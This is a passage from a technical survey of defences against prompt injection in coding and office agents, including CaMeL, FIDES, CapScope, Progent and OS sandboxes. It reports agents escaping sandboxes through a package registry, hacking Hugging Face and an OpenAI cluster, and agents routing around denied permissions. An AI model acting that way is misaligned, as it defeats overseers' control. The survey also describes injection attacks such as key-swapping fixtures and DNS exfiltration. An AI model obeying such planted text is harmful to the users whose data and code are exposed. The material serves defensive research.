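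If P is a harmful request and α is an added ending of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions must be exactly P. Erase-and-check is therefore at least as likely to flag the disguised request as the filter is to flag the original. Averaged over a distribution of harmful requests, this gives the certificate

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)], for all |α| ≤ d

The certificate holds for every possible ending of that length and requires no assumptions about how the model or the filter works internally.

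This defense requires extra computation. Protecting against an added ending of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker could insert tokens anywhere, the defender would have to try every way of removing up to d of them. For a 100-token prompt and d = 3, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions. False alarms also become more common, because a single flagged version is enough to reject the prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, 21 runs could lead it to reject as many as 21% of harmless prompts.

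The certificate also doesn't fit indirect injection. It protects against an addition that hides a harmful request, but in an injection the developer's request is harmless and the addition does the harm. Treating the planted instruction as P and its disguise as α doesn't solve this, because the attacker writes both and can word the instruction as a dull company procedure that the filter doesn't consider harmful. The certificate guarantees only that erase-and-check does at least as well as the filter, which in this case has failed.

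Other certificates use randomness. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the proof. If the attack fails on a single altered copy with probability α (a number here, no longer the added text), the probability that the defence works is

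Σ<sub>t=⌈N/2⌉</sub><sup>N</sup> C(N, t) α<sup>t</sup>(1 − α)<sup>N−t</sup>

With 11 copies, this is about 92% if α is 0.7, but about 8% if α is 0.3. As with MELON, repetition helps only if the defence already works more than half the time.

The proof calculates α by assuming that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change, and works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this rule with one in which an attack changed this much still has a small probability of succeeding. Either rule could suit the meaningless strings that gradient methods produce, which often stop working after small changes, but a planted instruction in plain English usually still works after a few spelling mistakes. *CluCERT* (2025) similarly describes certificates based on hiding random words as ineffective against attacks that preserve the meaning.

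All these certificates hold only if the attacker's text is within a set distance of some original. An attacker who plants a README or a test fixture writes the whole file, so there is no original to compare it with. Raising d to the length of the file doesn't help, because the shortened versions then contain less and less of the attacker's text until nothing remains.

*SMSR* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, uses a limit that fits this attacker better. Its certificate assumes that the attacker can write anything, but only in a certain number of the entries the agent might retrieve. The principle resembles a vote. If an agent worked out an answer separately from each of five entries, an attacker who controlled two couldn't change an answer on which the other three agreed.

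Coding agents could use this kind of vote for questions that several independent sources answer, such as how to call a popular library. But a failing test has only one output, and the agent has no other source to compare it with.

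## CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted data

The defences described so far try to stop a model from obeying untrusted text, or to limit how far the text can change its answer. Another approach assumes that any model that reads the text may obey it, so a second model that never sees the text chooses the actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It offers a guarantee about the effects of the agent's actions, but the agent must plan before it reads anything, which programmers rarely do.

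### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete all her messages, only the quarantined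 model receives it, and that model can't delete anything.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can show the privileged model the answer after checking that it is on the list.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, which fails if the user pastes in text from a stranger.

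The CaMeL paper describes another gap, using the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan: find the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make it return a different address. The assistant would then carry out every step as planned but send the document to the attacker.

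This example shows the difference between two properties that Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide the conditions. Willison's pattern provides only control-flow integrity.

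### Sending Bob his document

CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning) keeps both models but has the privileged one write a complete program first. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

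```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
address  = quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which give their holder permission to use a file. A value computed from another value inherits that value's history.

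| Value | What the interpreter knows about it |
|---|---|
| notes | It comes from a file that other people can edit |
| address | The quarantined model extracted it from the notes |
| name | The quarantined model extracted it from the notes |
| document | It comes from the user's drive, has its own list of permitted readers, and was selected using the name |

Before each call, the interpreter checks a policy. A reasonable policy for sending email would require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source or to have been approved by the user already. Bob's address comes from the notes, so unless the user has approved it, the interpreter stops and asks her, even if nobody has tampered with the notes. The check depends on where the address came from, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the attacker's text is.

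An attacker could instead leave the address alone and change the document's name, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. A policy can prevent this by checking whether the recipient is allowed to read the document. But if Bob is allowed to read both documents, the policy permits the email and he gets the wrong one.

The right policy also depends on the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a similar email program with a policy that requires the subject and body to be trusted but accepts an untrusted recipient. This policy might be acceptable for a routine reminder, but it would let Bob's document go to an attacker if the document counted as trusted.

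### What CaMeL guarantees

Whatever the untrusted text contains and whatever the quarantined model returns, CaMeL makes only the calls in the program, and only if the policy permits them. Neither model has to recognise an attack. The guarantee does depend on several other things:

- The user's request contains no text from an attacker.
- The interpreter tracks the tags correctly, and nothing can bypass it.
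- The tools attach the right tags to the data they return.
- The policy forbids the harmful calls.

The privileged model must also write a program that does what the user wants. An attacker can't influence this step, but the model can still make a mistake.

According to Willison, CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection is still not fully solved, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies. They also worry that users will get tired of approval requests and accept them all, as many users of Claude Code seem to have done.

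The guarantee doesn't make the output correct. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss. The program reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to an address fixed in advance. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another call, but it can replace the whole text of the email.

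Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss of seven percentage points is modest compared with PIGuard's in Nasr and colleagues' tests. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

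A result of zero is stronger evidence here than for a detector, because CaMeL's design rules out any call that isn't in the program. But fixed attacks may not reveal a mistake in a policy or a tag, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested CaMeL and similar systems mainly on fixed attacks. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a similar system that checks every tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues caution that they tested only one weak model and one attack template, and that an optimised attack might succeed more often.

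### Secrets that leak through the choice of action

CaMeL's developers also demonstrated side channels in their system. Narisetty and colleagues trace these to a classic problem in information-flow control, the practice of labelling data and tracking where it goes. The problem is that a program's visible behaviour can reveal a secret even if no call contains it.

For example, suppose a program opens a public web page only if a confidential file mentions a merger. The request itself contains nothing confidential, but whoever runs the website can infer from whether the agent visited whether the file mentions a merger. If the program opened the page a secret number of times, the website's operator could learn that number by counting the visits in the log.

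Refusals can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a formal model of an agent with CaMeL-style tags and private notes. An attacker who sees the arguments of refused calls can learn about the notes whenever the quarantined model's answer depends on them. Seeing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless in this formal model. An agent that logs refused calls with their arguments in a public build report could therefore leak the data the refusals were meant to protect.

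### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, rather than requiring a complete program in advance. The software around the planner tracks what could have influenced each choice.

Every value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

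FIDES can then enforce two basic rules. A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. A call that sends information to a group of recipients R may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S

where S is the set of people who may read that information. A designer can also set rules for individual arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

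Under these rules, an ordinary agent quickly gets stuck. Once it has read an untrusted email, every later choice could depend on that email, so the software has to treat all those choices as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted values into hidden variables, as Willison's controller does, and leaving trusted values visible. The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable directly, but then its later choices become untrusted.

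How well this works depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final response would work whatever the data contain. Sending a colleague a summary of three emails is data-independent, because the planner can pass on the summary without reading it. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the planner's next call depends on what the emails say.

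For such tasks, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and show that answer to the planner. The answer is still untrusted, but a single bit can't carry an instruction, so the policy may accept it. After k such questions, an attacker could steer the agent onto any of up to 2<sup>k</sup> paths. The planner would still choose the tool calls on each path.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The results below are for GPT-4o with no attacks, and the last column shows how many of the tasks are data-dependent.

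| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

When both used the same checks, FIDES completed on average about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that used the hidden variables better. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file makes any later payment untrusted.

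In tests with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables let the agent do more work while the checks are on.

The test made the labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company deploying FIDES wouldn't know in advance which data attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The test also left out the yes-or-no answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so it doesn't show how much those answers help.

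Costa and colleagues also prove that tracking labels this way can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that a particular sequence of steps can't copy a secret into public data. Formally, let g be the effect of that sequence on the stored data. If two sets of stored data, d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, have the same public part, then g(d<sub>1</sub>) and g(d<sub>2</sub>) must also have the same public part.

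This definition takes the sequence as given, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of sequence. The visit to the web page in the merger example would not violate it. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out that leak too. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing it would essentially mean banning every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input).

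### A plan for fixing a failing test

For the failing authentication test in the running example, CaMeL's privileged model could write this program before anyone runs the test:

```
report = run_tests("auth")
path   = quarantined("Which file is at fault?", report)
source = read_file(path)
patch  = quarantined("Fix this file", source, report)
write_file(path, patch)
run_tests("auth")
```

The test report and source code come from the repository, so they are untrusted, as are the path and patch derived from them. If the report contains the planted notice about a new signing key, the quarantined model may put the attacker's key in the patch. If it does, the interpreter writes the patch to the file as the program specifies, and the attack succeeds without violating control-flow integrity.

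A policy rejecting every patch that depends on untrusted data would stop the attack, but it would also stop every genuine repair, since the agent needs the error message and the existing code to write one.

Constrained answers can limit which file the repair changes, but not what the patch contains, which is the larger part of the problem. FIDES could make the quarantined model choose the path from a list of the module's files. An attacker could then direct the repair to the wrong file in the module, but not to the developer's SSH settings. The patch can't come from a list, because nobody knows in advance what the correct code is.

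The program also depends on the first repair working. If the test still fails, the cause could be an outdated package, a missing service or an error in another module, and each would require different commands. A plan with ten possible next steps at each of six stages would have a million paths.

The program could instead be a much shorter loop that gets the next command from the quarantined model, runs it, and repeats until the tests pass. The attacker couldn't change this program either, but planted text could determine every command it runs. Control-flow integrity is therefore useful only if the plan is specific, and a plan for debugging an unfamiliar project can't be very specific.

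Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe six secure designs and apply them to ten kinds of agent, from a booking assistant to a software engineering agent. For the software engineering agent, they recommend only the dual-LLM pattern. In their safest version, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters, and the coding agent receives only this list.

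They consider it unlikely that an injection would survive the conversion, but they haven't proved it, and a short instruction can fit in 30 characters. The conversion also removes all explanations and examples. The agent might still learn enough to call a library, but it couldn't learn from a list of functions why a test had failed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. This doubt applies to coding agents with shell access, which are about as general-purpose as agents can be. The researchers recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

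### Tasks that need a new plan

AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues count more tasks as data-dependent, but a branch written in advance can handle some of those. Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and managing GitHub repositories, all of which require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first.

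The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o. The DRIFT system plans in advance but can approve departures from the plan.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also scored zero on both measures with the other three models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate is little evidence of security here, because an agent that did nothing would get the same score.

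Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to the fixed program, but there may be other reasons. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own tests on this benchmark because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL relies on the user to approve calls that its policy doesn't allow automatically. The result shows that CaMeL can't be used as is for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that CaMeL would complete nothing with suitable policies and a user present.

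### Branching plans and short hints

Two projects from 2026 try to extend this separation to less predictable tasks. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes one large program with branches for whatever the agent might encounter, such as a cookie banner or a login page. As the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen, and yes-or-no checks determine which branch to take.

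These programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Foerster and colleagues argue that this is possible because the same situations recur on a screen. Some situations recur in programming too, such as a missing package, but the cause of a bug is much harder to anticipate.

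An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program has a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. A coding agent with a planned branch for missing packages would have a similar weakness, because a false error message could send it down that branch and supply the name of a malicious package.

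*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed plan and applies the separation to bug fixing. Its Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run anything. Its Safe Agent edits the code and runs commands but never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and can send it a short hint about what to do next. The harness truncates or blocks hints that exceed a set length, and an injection detector checks the rest.

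Hu and colleagues report that the system prevented injections while remaining highly useful on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. They don't claim a proof. The system's security depends on their observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts, which don't fit in a short hint. A better attacker might find shorter attacks, and some attacks need very little text, such as a false statement that login tokens should last 30 days.

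The bug-fixing version protects only against the text of the bug report. The Safe Agent reads the repository directly and sees the full output of the commands it runs, because it couldn't debug the code without them. A notice printed by a planted test fixture would therefore reach it in full, without passing through the hint channel.

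## CapScope: fixing a coding agent's permissions in advance

CapScope, a system that Bouras and colleagues built at Peking University, also lets the planted notice reach an agent in full, but it limits what that agent can do next. In the running example, one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The agent that reads the notice about the signing key can't write files, so if it tries to replace the key, the harness blocks the attempt.

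CapScope applies least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. Security engineers have followed this principle since the 1970s. It is harder to apply to a coding agent than to an ordinary program because the agent's job changes with every request.

### Permissions for one repair

The developer asks the coding agent to fix the failing authentication tests. Before the harness opens any file, it sends a language model her request and the names of the project's files and directories. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a set of permissions called the ceiling, which then stays fixed. Here the ceiling lets the agents read the whole project, write anything under `src/`, and run `pytest` and the type checker `mypy`.

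An agent called the orchestrator divides up the work. It starts a runner, which is allowed to read the test directory and run `pytest`, and later a patcher, which is also allowed to write source code. When the runner runs the tests, the poisoned fixture prints its notice, and the runner might then try to write the attacker's key into `src/auth/keys.py`. The harness blocks the call because the runner has no write permission.

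A list of forbidden actions wouldn't have helped, because such a list wouldn't include editing an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would also have failed, because it would have to allow writing under `src/` for the repair, and the runner would then have the same permission.

### Mint, Derive and Invoke

Bouras and colleagues call each permission a capability and write it as Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a path lies under `src/`. CaMeL also uses the word "capability", but for its tags on data. In CapScope the model still refers to a file by name, as the user of the Tymshare compiler did, but the harness checks whether this particular agent may use it.

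The Mint rule creates permissions. A trusted procedure P takes the trusted input I, meaning the request and the file names, and returns a set of capabilities C. The harness adds C to the ceiling D, which starts out empty:

P(I) = C, and D becomes D ∪ C

The Derive rule applies when an agent delegates work. It requests a set of capabilities C′ for the sub-agent, and the harness grants only those that fit within the ceiling:

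Σ<sub>sub</sub> = { c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D }

The symbol ⪯ means that c′ has the same type of effect as c and accepts no call that c would reject. Permission to write one file under `src/` can therefore be derived from permission to write the whole directory, but not the other way round. If the sub-agent delegates in turn, its own set limits the permissions it can pass on.

The Invoke rule checks every tool call. A call to tool t with arguments a runs only if the agent's own set Σ contains some Cap[e, φ] such that

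eff(t) = e and φ(a) is true

where eff(t) is the type of effect that the tool has.

Together, these rules imply that no agent can exceed the ceiling. If a call runs, Invoke guarantees that a capability in the agent's set covers it. Derive guarantees that this capability is no broader than one in the ceiling, so the ceiling covers the call too. The harness fixed the ceiling before reading any file, so nothing written in those files can extend it. The user can approve an extra permission during the session, which counts as a new Mint.

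This guarantee doesn't rule out the attack in the example, because the key file is under `src/`, where the ceiling allows an agent to edit it. The runner can't edit the file because its own set is smaller, and the harness fixed that set before the runner saw the notice. The runner could still report the notice to the orchestrator, which could then ask the patcher to replace the key, and none of the three rules would prevent that.

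### Three successful attacks in 75 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. They planted an instruction to run one of the project's utilities or write to a project file. The instruction appeared in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. Either action could be reasonable in other maintenance work, but fixing the bug didn't require it. The action left a marker on disk, so software could check whether it had happened.

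The CapScope evaluation compared four conditions, with three trials for each combination of project and location, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests. All four agents used the qwen3.5-flash model.

| Condition | Injected action happened | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
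| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The model was no more cautious with CapScope than without it. It still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, but the harness blocked the action in 31 of them.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads before delegating. Bouras and colleagues give two causes. Sometimes a sub-agent had a broader permission than it needed, such as write access to a directory when it had to edit only one file. In other cases, the injected text influenced how the orchestrator described a subtask, and the sub-agent received the permission the attacker wanted. The sub-agents' actions were within the ceiling, so the attacks succeeded without violating the guarantee.

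CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the first model call had left out the permission to write source code. In two others, the runner found the right edit but the workflow never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time. Agents often repeated a blocked call, which helps explain why the average run took more than twice as long as one without restrictions.

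The experiment used only one model and small projects, and the attack texts were fixed. An attacker who knew about CapScope would probably aim the text at the orchestrator to influence what it delegates. The three successful attacks suggest that this can work, so 4% isn't a reliable estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed.

### What CapScope leaves open

An injection that reaches the patcher can exploit the patcher's own permissions. For example, if the injection leads the patcher to write a 30-day token lifetime into the file being repaired, CapScope allows the edit.

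CapScope doesn't protect secrets either. Its read permissions apply to the file-reading tool, but agents can always run search commands such as `grep` and `find`, which may look outside the permitted directories. An agent could find a secret this way and write it into a file it is allowed to edit.

An attacker might also use file names. The model that predicts the ceiling isn't given file contents, but it is given file names, which contributors choose and which can be long enough to contain an instruction. If such a name led the model to predict a broader ceiling, the guarantee would apply to the wrong ceiling. Bouras and colleagues didn't test this.

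CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command joined to it. The largest gap is that running `pytest` also runs the project's own code. An injected patcher could add malicious code that the verifier then runs along with the tests, and that code could change files far outside the ceiling.

### Progent's changeable rules

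CapScope has to predict a task's permissions before anyone has looked at the code. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can revise permissions as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes after a tool returns a result.

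An attacker can influence those proposals by planting text in the result. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. The harness accepts the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. So between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

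On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. That test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request for more permissions. Monotonic confinement offers no protection when every expansion is approved, so the 1.0% measures how well the policy-writing model resisted the attacks. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer wouldn't have much work.

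Programming may need many more approvals, because an agent often discovers what it has to do as it works. Progent completed only 6.7% of Li and colleagues' tasks, which all require a change of plan. Progent is also hard to add to a finished coding agent. The simplest way to install it is to put a proxy in front of the agent's MCP servers, but the proxy can't check built-in tools, which in a coding agent usually include the shell and the file editor.

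In the small adaptive test of June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues attacked the model that writes Progent's policies. The planted text presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. They tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole study three times.

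| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average, probably because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent itself. The office tasks lower every average, since no attack worked there even without a defence. Without those tasks, the averages would be 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

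CapScope reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues call their result preliminary, and haven't yet tested CapScope against an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted calls.

### Limits enforced by the operating system

Neither CapScope nor Progent controls a program after it has started. An operating-system sandbox does, because it applies to every process the agent starts, including those started by other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to enforce limits there, since attackers often use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. It treats three limits as mandatory:

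- Processes can connect only to known, approved destinations.
- They can't write files outside the project directory.
- The agent can't change its own configuration files, wherever they are, even with the user's approval.

The third limit is necessary because many harnesses run hooks and start MCP servers outside the sandbox. It would have stopped CurXecute, in which a Slack message led Cursor to add a malicious server to `mcp.json`.

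Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, explains why the file and network limits depend on each other. With no network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, such as an SSH key. If it had no file limit, it could reach the network by changing a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. All traffic from Claude Code's sandbox goes through a proxy outside it, which checks the destination.

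Secrets are safest outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for Git. A proxy checks this credential and that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, then attaches the real GitHub token. A hijacked agent could still push bad code to that branch, but it couldn't steal the token.

These limits hold whatever the model does and whatever program it runs, as long as the sandbox and proxy work correctly and are configured properly. Anthropic claimed that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated". In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic is more careful, warning that an agent with network access can leak anything it can read, and that it can modify any project it can write to. The sandbox would therefore let the runner replace the signing key, which is stored in the project. CapScope would block that edit,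 and the sandbox would contain any malicious code that `pytest` ran, so a developer has good reason to use both.

The list of permitted destinations is easy to get wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which an injected instruction used `ping`, a command for testing connections that the harness allowed without approval. The command's DNS lookup carried secrets to the attacker's server. NVIDIA recommends allowing DNS lookups only through trusted servers. This helps only if those servers refuse unknown domains, because an ordinary DNS server would pass the query on.

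Stricter limits also interfere with normal work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability, and any tool that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Even installing a package requires a connection to the registry. When the agent needs something the sandbox doesn't allow, the harness usually has to block the action or prompt the developer.

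### Approval fatigue

Developers who receive many such questions tend to stop reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but they do seem to consider it. This suggests asking developers to review something like CapScope's ceiling once, instead of every command. Bouras and colleagues turned user approval off in their experiment, so they have no evidence on how well people would review a ceiling.

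Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because the agent can act within the sandbox's limits without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares this with the "always allow" button, which also reduces approval fatigue but expands what the agent can do without making that clear to the user. NVIDIA rejects permanent approvals for anything that breaks the sandbox's isolation and wants a new decision each time. Asking each time is safer only if these exceptions are rare, because frequent prompts would bring the fatigue back.

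An agent's permission requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often reviewing a request prevents damage.

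Denying a request doesn't always prevent the action, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the command, but if she objected to the action itself, the agent may still carry it out in a way that doesn't need approval.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general case for enforcing limits outside the model. An operating system treats any program as potentially hostile and checks its requests, whatever the program's purpose. The paper argues that a harness should treat its model the same way. A model that resists injection still reduces the number of attacks, but security shouldn't depend on that resistance. The same checks apply when a model makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own.

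One objection is that a capable model will find a way out of any sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during internal evaluations. Some of the models' safeguards were turned off, and no outside attacker was directing the agents. They used a shared package registry they had access to, both to send messages between separate sandboxes and to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

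The paper replies that the sandbox was incomplete. The agents needed the registry only to download packages, but the registry would also make other requests on their behalf, and nothing checked those. This diagnosis is convincing, and coding agents could be exposed to the same problem because they usually need a package registry too. It is a weaker defence of sandboxing in general, because one could blame any escape on an incomplete sandbox.

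A better argument is that engineers can inspect a policy and improve it without losing earlier protections. If they remove a permission and change nothing else, every action the policy blocked before stays blocked, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

Someone still has to write the policy. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task may be a single sentence in English. Ideally, the formal policy would agree with that sentence about every possible action. According to the paper, this is impossible to check directly because the sentence is ambiguous. CapScope and Progent both use a language model to translate the task into a policy. In CapScope's experiment, the model twice left out a permission the repair needed, which was easy to notice because the repair failed. An overly broad permission doesn't make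 the repair fail, so it may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

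## Machine-checked security theorems for agents

The arguments behind CaMeL's and CapScope's guarantees are short enough for a reader to check. Longer proofs can hide mistakes, so two projects in 2026 used the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle to check their security theorems about agents. Bhatt and colleagues also used Lean.

The project that used Isabelle is PlanTERS, the framework that Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey presents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. Its definitions and proofs take about 31,600 lines of Isabelle. Claude Code helped write the proofs, but that matters little because Isabelle checked them all.

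Like Lean, Isabelle can't check whether a real system fits the definitions. Dongol lists seven assumptions that the software around a model has to satisfy. For instance, every tool call must go through the monitor, which allows or refuses it, and showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server. If a product breaks one of these assumptions, the theorem remains true but doesn't apply to that product.

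### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference, the strictest common definition of secrecy, requires that what an attacker sees doesn't depend on the user's secrets. This rules out some useful agents. Suppose a user tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker can ask for a meeting and receive the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by following her instruction. She could list the permitted disclosures, but she would need a new list for each task.

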